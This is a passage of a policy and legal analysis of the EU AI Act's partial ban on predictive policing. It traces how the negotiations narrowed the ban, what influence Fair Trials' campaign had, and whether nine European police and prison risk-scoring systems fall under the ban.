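The texts support a reasonable case for the governments' side, though the governments may or may not have argued it this way in the trilogues. Parliament had accepted in its 2021 resolution that AI could help police combat terrorist financing and the online sexual abuse of children. Its proposed ban was also very broad, covering any AI assessment of reoffending based on profiling, personality or past crimes, even for decisions officials would have to make anyway. The Commission's high-risk category would have let authorities keep the tools that met its requirements.

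How convincing this is depends on what is wrong with prediction. If the problem is inaccurate or biased scores, testing could in principle separate the bad tools from the good ones. If the data protection authorities are right that classifying people by their future behaviour is itself an affront to dignity, improving a tool's accuracy does not make it more acceptable. The authorities also pointed out that calling a system high-risk does not make its use lawful, since police would still have to comply with data protection law.

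### What the December 2023 agreement dropped

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. They kept a ban on predicting whether individuals will commit crimes but removed much of what Parliament had added.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Agreement, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is assessed | Individuals and groups | Individuals |
| What is predicted | Criminal and administrative offences | Criminal offences |
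| Prohibited basis | Profiling, personality traits and characteristics (including location), or past criminal behaviour | Solely profiling, or personality traits and characteristics |

The most important change was the addition of the word "solely". Parliament's version would have banned a tool like HART, which relied mostly on suspects' criminal histories, whatever else it took into account. Under the agreement, a police force can argue that its system is allowed because it also uses other information.

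Dropping groups from the ban matters for systems that do not identify anyone in advance. The Sensing Project, for example, scored cars before officers knew who was inside. A ban on assessing groups could have covered the project more easily than a ban limited to individuals.

Fair Trials' *Partial ban on 'predictive' policing and crime prediction systems*, written before the final text was published, calls the result "significantly weaker" than Parliament's version and objects that it leaves out geographic systems. The first criticism is right. The second is a fair complaint about the law, but the trilogues were not mainly to blame, since Parliament had never clearly included those systems. Fair Trials also criticised exemptions elsewhere in the Act. Police would not have to publish details of their high-risk systems in a public database, and the Act would not apply to national security at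 all. Ferris still called the partial ban "a small victory".

### How much did the report matter?

Fair Trials led the coalition and had access to lawmakers. It listed Vitanov as a panellist for the report's launch, and the draft ban of April 2022 was based partly on discrimination and the presumption of innocence, the two main grounds in *Automating Injustice*. This does not establish that the report caused the ban, and the dates suggest that it was not the only cause.

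The civil liberties committee had backed Vitanov's text on 29 June 2021, by 36 votes to 24 with 6 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities*. The vote came ten weeks before the report appeared, and the paragraph opposing predictive policing was already almost in its final form. The report therefore cannot have inspired the paragraph, though it could have helped to defend it against amendments in October. Vitanov's place on the panel may only show that Fair Trials invited a politician who already agreed with it.

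Others had asked for a ban earlier. Chander (2020), in *Recommendations for a Fundamental Rights-based Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, listed predictive policing among the uses that EDRi wanted the EU to prohibit. In January 2021, EDRi's *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021) told the Commission that it "must legally prohibit" predictive policing, because such systems reinforce racial bias and undermine the presumption of innocence. Fair Trials signed the call. Civil society groups had therefore raised these two grounds well before the report. The data protection authorities had put forward the draft ban's other ground, human dignity, in June.

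Fair Trials may have come to the idea of a ban fairly late. In an undated policy paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence for Use in Criminal Justice Systems in the EU*, it asked mainly for standards on design, testing and disclosure, and wanted AI kept out of criminal justice entirely only "in some cases". The paper was most likely written before the AI Act proposal, because it discusses the Commission's 2020 White Paper as the current step towards legislation. The organisation's website stores it in a folder for January 2022, which would make it a retreat from the report, but the same folder also holds the August 2021 consultation response.

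Fair Trials has said in later publicity that it "first called for a ban in 2021", which is consistent with the January letter. The statement describes its own campaign and does not mean that Fair Trials was the first to make the demand.

To show its influence, Fair Trials quotes Tudorache, Benifei and Birgit Sippel, a German member of the civil liberties committee. All three criticise predictive policing in terms close to Fair Trials' own, but none mentions the report in the quoted remarks. García Majado credits the data protection authorities and the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, with recommending additional prohibitions. She also says that non-governmental organisations such as AlgorithmWatch, EDRi and Access Now played an important part. These organisations all signed the coalition's statement, so some of that credit may belong indirectly to Fair Trials.

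The campaign's influence is most plausible in the changes Parliament made between April 2022 and May 2023. Fair Trials had complained that the draft ignored places, and the committees then added groups and a person's location, but they could have taken both ideas from Parliament's own 2021 resolution. The report's most distinctive contribution was its European evidence. The resolution's examples of abandoned predictive policing all came from the United States, while the report gave anyone amending the AI Act after September 2021 nine documented cases from inside the EU.

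## What does the law now ban, and would it reach the systems in the report?

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act has prohibited supplying or using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that an individual will commit a criminal offence, if the assessment is "based solely on" profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, provided that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity.

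The ban covers only systems that meet all of these conditions. The European Commission explained how it interprets them in its February 2025 guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, and the Court of Justice of the EU has final authority over how the conditions are interpreted.

### What counts as an AI system

The final AI Act defines AI more narrowly than the 2021 draft. A system counts as AI only if it "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. The Act's preamble excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

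This makes points-based tools hard to classify. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) classify both machine learning and expert systems as AI. Expert systems draw conclusions from knowledge that human specialists have encoded, and the guidelines give early software for medical diagnosis as an example. A checklist that adds up points set by a police officer looks like a system of human rules, but a tool that applies psychologists' knowledge to judge how dangerous someone is could count as an expert system.

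Simple statistical tools may also fall outside the definition. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, the Commission excludes prediction systems that do no better than a basic statistical rule, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects that the Commission excludes some methods because of their performance, even though they are technically machine learning, and treats long use of a method as a sign that it is only basic data processing. The objection is strong in criminal justice, where several risk tools are old and simple but still affect whether someone goes free. Fair Trials had asked for a ban on all automated decision-making systems of this type, which would have avoided the problem.

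### Whose offences, and which ones

The ban covers predictions at any stage, from crime prevention to decisions about pre-trial detention or release from prison. It can therefore protect people before they become suspects, when the presumption of innocence generally does not yet apply. It can also apply to private companies, such as when police ask a contractor to search bank and travel records for likely human traffickers.

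The ban does not cover predictions of administrative offences, such as minor traffic violations. A government cannot avoid the ban by relabelling a crime as administrative, because the Court of Justice looks at the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. The ban also does not cover predictions about companies, although a sole trader may count as a natural person.

The ban's largest omission is place-based systems, which do not normally assess individuals. The Commission's example is a system that scores parts of a city for burglary or knife crime using past crime rates and street maps. If software then uses an area's score to help rate a person who lives there, the Commission would treat it as a person-based system, and the ban could apply.

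### The word "solely"

*Automating Injustice* had criticised the same word, "solely", in EU data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive sets a similar rule for police and criminal justice authorities. Fair Trials objected that neither article covers decisions that an official approves mainly on the basis of the automated output. It quoted a Spanish law professor who said, about the prison tool RisCanvi, that Article 22 "has a big hole for these cases".

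The AI Act's later ban also depends on the word "solely". In data protection law, the word concerns how a decision is made, so human review can exempt a decision from the rule. In Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act, it concerns what a prediction is based on. Adding a reviewer should therefore not be enough to avoid the ban, and a police force would need to base the prediction on additional evidence.

The Commission tries to prevent token additions by requiring any other element to be "real, substantial and meaningful". For example, it presumes that a system is prohibited if it predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Adding one irrelevant fact to that list would not exempt the system from the ban. It is less clear what would, and the Commission says that this needs a case-by-case assessment.

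The hardest question is how to treat a criminal record. A program that predicts offending from someone's record alone is profiling them, and seems to rely solely on profiling. But a conviction is also an objective and verifiable fact. Parliament's version of the ban listed past criminal behaviour as a prohibited basis for prediction, and a court could infer from the removal of that wording that lawmakers wanted to allow such predictions.

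The Commission leans towards allowing such tools for people who are already in the criminal justice system. In one of its examples, an AI tool helps a judge decide on pre-trial detention for someone accused of a serious crime. The tool's data include criminal histories, income and employment status, yet the Commission places it outside the ban. It does the same for a tool that assesses whether a prisoner should get early release, provided it only supports a human assessment of past offences and behaviour relevant to rehabilitation.

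These examples stretch the wording of the exception, which refers to a person's "involvement" in a criminal activity. A convicted prisoner's involvement in the original crime has been settled. The question at an early-release hearing is whether the prisoner will commit another crime, and facts about the first crime are not directly linked to one that has not happened.

### The case for the narrower wording

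A ban without the word "solely" would have taken tools away from officials who have to make these decisions anyway. EU law requires some of these predictions. For example, a 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires authorities to assess the risk that people convicted of such offences will reoffend, and banks must by law screen customers for money laundering. If a well-tested tool makes such predictions better than unaided judgement, banning it could lead to more wrongful detentions and more victims.

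The narrower wording also fits the principle behind the ban, that people should be judged on their actual behaviour. A system that flags someone for their nationality and address violates this principle, but one that helps investigators examine two people who have been discussing gun purchases in a dark web chat group is consistent with it. The Commission uses a similar case to illustrate the exception.

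This defence is weaker for lists that police create on their own initiative. It also depends on other rules to stop bad tools, so the Act's alternative to a ban matters.

### The high-risk rules and national security

The law normally classes an AI system as high-risk if police use it to assess a person's risk of offending and it does not rely solely on profiling or personality. The people overseeing the system need the training and authority to question its output, and they need to be aware of automation bias, which was one of Fair Trials' concerns.

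A burglary map can fall outside both the EU AI Act's ban and its high-risk rules, because the ban and the high-risk entry for crime prediction both concern risks posed by natural persons. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, is therefore too broad when it says that a system which does not meet all the conditions of the ban "will nevertheless be classified as" high-risk. Fair Trials' own recommendation, read narrowly, leaves the same gap.

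The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for national security. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on who operates it, so a police force can't rely on it for ordinary crime prevention. If a system serves both national security and law enforcement, the Act applies to its law enforcement use. Terrorism belongs to both fields, so the Act could leave an intelligence agency free to use the same terrorism profile that the Commission would forbid to the police.

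Because Denmark has an opt-out from parts of EU justice policy, it may decide not to apply the ban fully to law enforcement.

### Applying the ban to the nine EU systems

The table applies the Commission's reading to the systems as Fair Trials described them in 2021. No court or regulator has endorsed this analysis.

| System | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| ProKid | Probably banned | Closely matches an example the Commission calls likely to be prohibited |
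| Top400 | Uncertain | Officials set the criteria, but ProKid ratings also fed into the list |
| Sensing Project | Uncertain | Relied heavily on profiling, but may not have been AI |
| Top600 | Probably outside | Officials set the criteria, which include convictions |
| RADAR-iTE | Probably outside | Rule-based, and uses observed behaviour |
| RisCanvi | Probably outside | Supports staff assessments of prisoners |
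| Delia | Probably outside | Starts from crimes that have already happened |
| Crime Anticipation System | Outside | Forecasts areas |
| SKALA | Outside | Forecasts areas |

The Commission's examples of likely prohibited systems include an unnamed police tool that closely resembles ProKid. It assesses children "based on their relationships with other people and their supposed risk levels", the exact words Fair Trials used about ProKid. Both descriptions also mention a sibling or friend as a reason for a higher score, and both say that police register the children and refer them to youth care. The Commission names neither ProKid nor Fair Trials, but it almost certainly drew on the report or on something that repeated its text. This overlap is better evidence of the report's influence than anything in the negotiations over the Act.

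ProKid's developers built its algorithms using data on 31,769 children whom police had registered as suspects, victims or witnesses in 2007. This use of data makes ProKid more likely to count as AI than a checklist whose weights officials chose. The police could still argue that a child's own suspected offences are objective facts, but this argument would be weak for a child whose rating came from being a victim or from a relative's record.

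The ban seems unlikely to cover Amsterdam's Top600, despite the list's effects on people. Police and prosecutors chose its criteria, so software that only applied them would probably not be AI. The criteria also include convictions, which are stronger evidence than arrests. An arrest proves only that the police suspected someone, and lawyers for one man on the list argued that only convictions should count. The police's general description of such lists also mentions a score from a "Risk Assessment Instrument". If that instrument were AI and determined who was listed, the conclusion could change.

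The Top400 raises the same issue about human rules, but the city has also used ProKid assessments to add people to it. If ProKid is prohibited, the city can't lawfully use its predictions to choose children for the list. It could still apply the other criteria by hand.

The Sensing Project used several of the characteristics that the ban was meant to address. The Act's preamble mentions nationality and type of car, and a Romanian number plate is a rough sign of nationality. The police could have argued that they had set the scoring criteria themselves and that the system scored cars before officers knew who was inside. The second argument is less convincing, because the score led officers to check the identities of the driver and passengers as possible thieves. The project ended in 2020, so whether the ban would cover it is now a hypothetical question.

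German police use RADAR-iTE to assess whether people already known to the authorities as militant Islamists pose an acute risk of violence. Case workers enter information about a person's life and observable behaviour, and the tool rates the risk as high, conspicuous or moderate. Fair Trials calls it "rule-based", which could mean either a set of human-written rules, which the Act does not count as AI, or an expert system, which it does. Even if the tool is AI, the ban might not apply if its ratings rely on observed behaviour, such as preparations for an attack. A rating based mainly on someone's biography would be harder to defend. The national-security exclusion is a less certain defence, because the tool belongs to the Federal Criminal Police and the Act treats preventing threats to public security as police work.

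RisCanvi resembles the Commission's early-release example. Prison staff in Catalonia interview prisoners and assess up to 43 risk factors, including education and the criminal histories of the prisoner and their family. A committee can override the resulting score if it gives written reasons. The ban would probably not apply as long as the committee really assesses the case, but the argument for exempting the tool would be weaker if the committee routinely accepted the score. The tool might not even be high-risk, because the authorities decided against machine learning and a simple scoring formula may not count as AI.

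Delia, used by police in Milan, looks for robberies that the same person or gang may have committed and then predicts where and when the next one will happen. It probably falls outside the ban, even when it produces a profile of the expected robber, because it uses witness descriptions and video footage, which are facts about actual crimes. Its use of ethnicity raises a separate issue under the Law Enforcement Directive, which prohibits profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of sensitive data.

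The two remaining systems map where crime is likely. The Dutch Crime Anticipation System counts the known offenders living within 500 and 1,000 metres of a location and has used data on incomes, benefits and family size. These inputs may be proxies for ethnicity, but the system still produces a forecast for an area. SKALA forecasts burglaries and car thefts in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, using crime reports and neighbourhood data, some of it bought from a marketing company. Police respond to its forecasts with patrols, traffic checks and covert surveillance. The police's own evaluation in 2018 found no robust statistical evidence that SKALA had an effect, but the ban does not require place-based systems to be effective.

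Nor will the AI Act give the public a complete list of which systems are still running, because of the database exemption for police.

### Enforcement and the delayed safeguards

National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Each member state decides whether and how far regulators may fine public bodies, so in some countries a police force might break the ban without risking a fine.

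The rules on enforcing the prohibitions have applied only since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Member states were supposed to choose their authorities by August 2025, but the Commission reported in May 2026 that they were still doing so. Another post in the Future of Privacy Forum series gives August 2025 as the date the prohibitions became enforceable, probably because the Act's penalty provisions took effect then. According to the same post, no authority had announced any action over a prohibited practice as of early 2026.

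The rules for high-risk systems were also due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the publication date as 24 July. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The high-risk rules for uses such as policing will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

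As of December 2026, a person-based system that falls outside the ban does not have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems either. Data protection and discrimination law still apply and can have an effect. The Dutch justice ministry told the probation service to correct or stop using OxRec, a reoffending tool, after an investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The Commission's guidelines had cited a study of OxRec when describing the opportunities of crime prediction.

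### The 2026 review

The Commission must review the list of prohibited practices every year. It reported in its first review, published in May 2026, that most of the member states at a consultation meeting saw no need to change Article 5, and nine also said so in writing. But the meeting took place in May 2025, three months after the ban on crime prediction and the other prohibitions began to apply, and governments said they had too little experience to judge them.

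The Commission also held a public consultation in the summer of 2025 and received 547 responses, 56 of them from civil society organisations. Just over 10% of respondents proposed further prohibitions. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the existing list, so the result is weak evidence of support for that list.

The Commission singled out several concerns from the consultation, including manipulative design, scams, sexual deepfakes and emotion recognition in areas such as migration. Predictive policing was not among them. Some respondents may still have raised it, because the Commission did not list every proposal and said that existing rules already dealt with many of them.

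The review is also unlikely to identify problems with police scores. The Commission examined 3,791 reported AI incidents, mostly from media coverage, but people often don't know that police have scored them, and journalists may never hear about it. The review also looks for "new or emerging" practices that the Act does not cover, but burglary maps are an old practice, and lawmakers left them out of the ban despite campaigners' objections.

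Article 5 can be changed, however. The Digital Omnibus added bans, effective from 2 December 2026, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Lawmakers did not use the Omnibus to widen the ban on crime prediction.

### Continued use in the EU and the United Kingdom

Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, reported in *New Technology, Old Injustice* (2025) that police and prison authorities in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain were still using or developing prediction and profiling systems. They were not necessarily breaking the law, because many such systems fall outside the ban.

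The AI Act does not restrict British police forces' use of these tools in the UK. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that almost three-quarters of UK police forces had used predictive systems, most of them place-based. Statewatch found the same year that OASys, the offender assessment system for England and Wales, was being used to profile more than 1,300 people a day. Statewatch also revealed that the Ministry of Justice was studying whether data on offenders could help predict who would commit murder. The ministry said the project was for research only.
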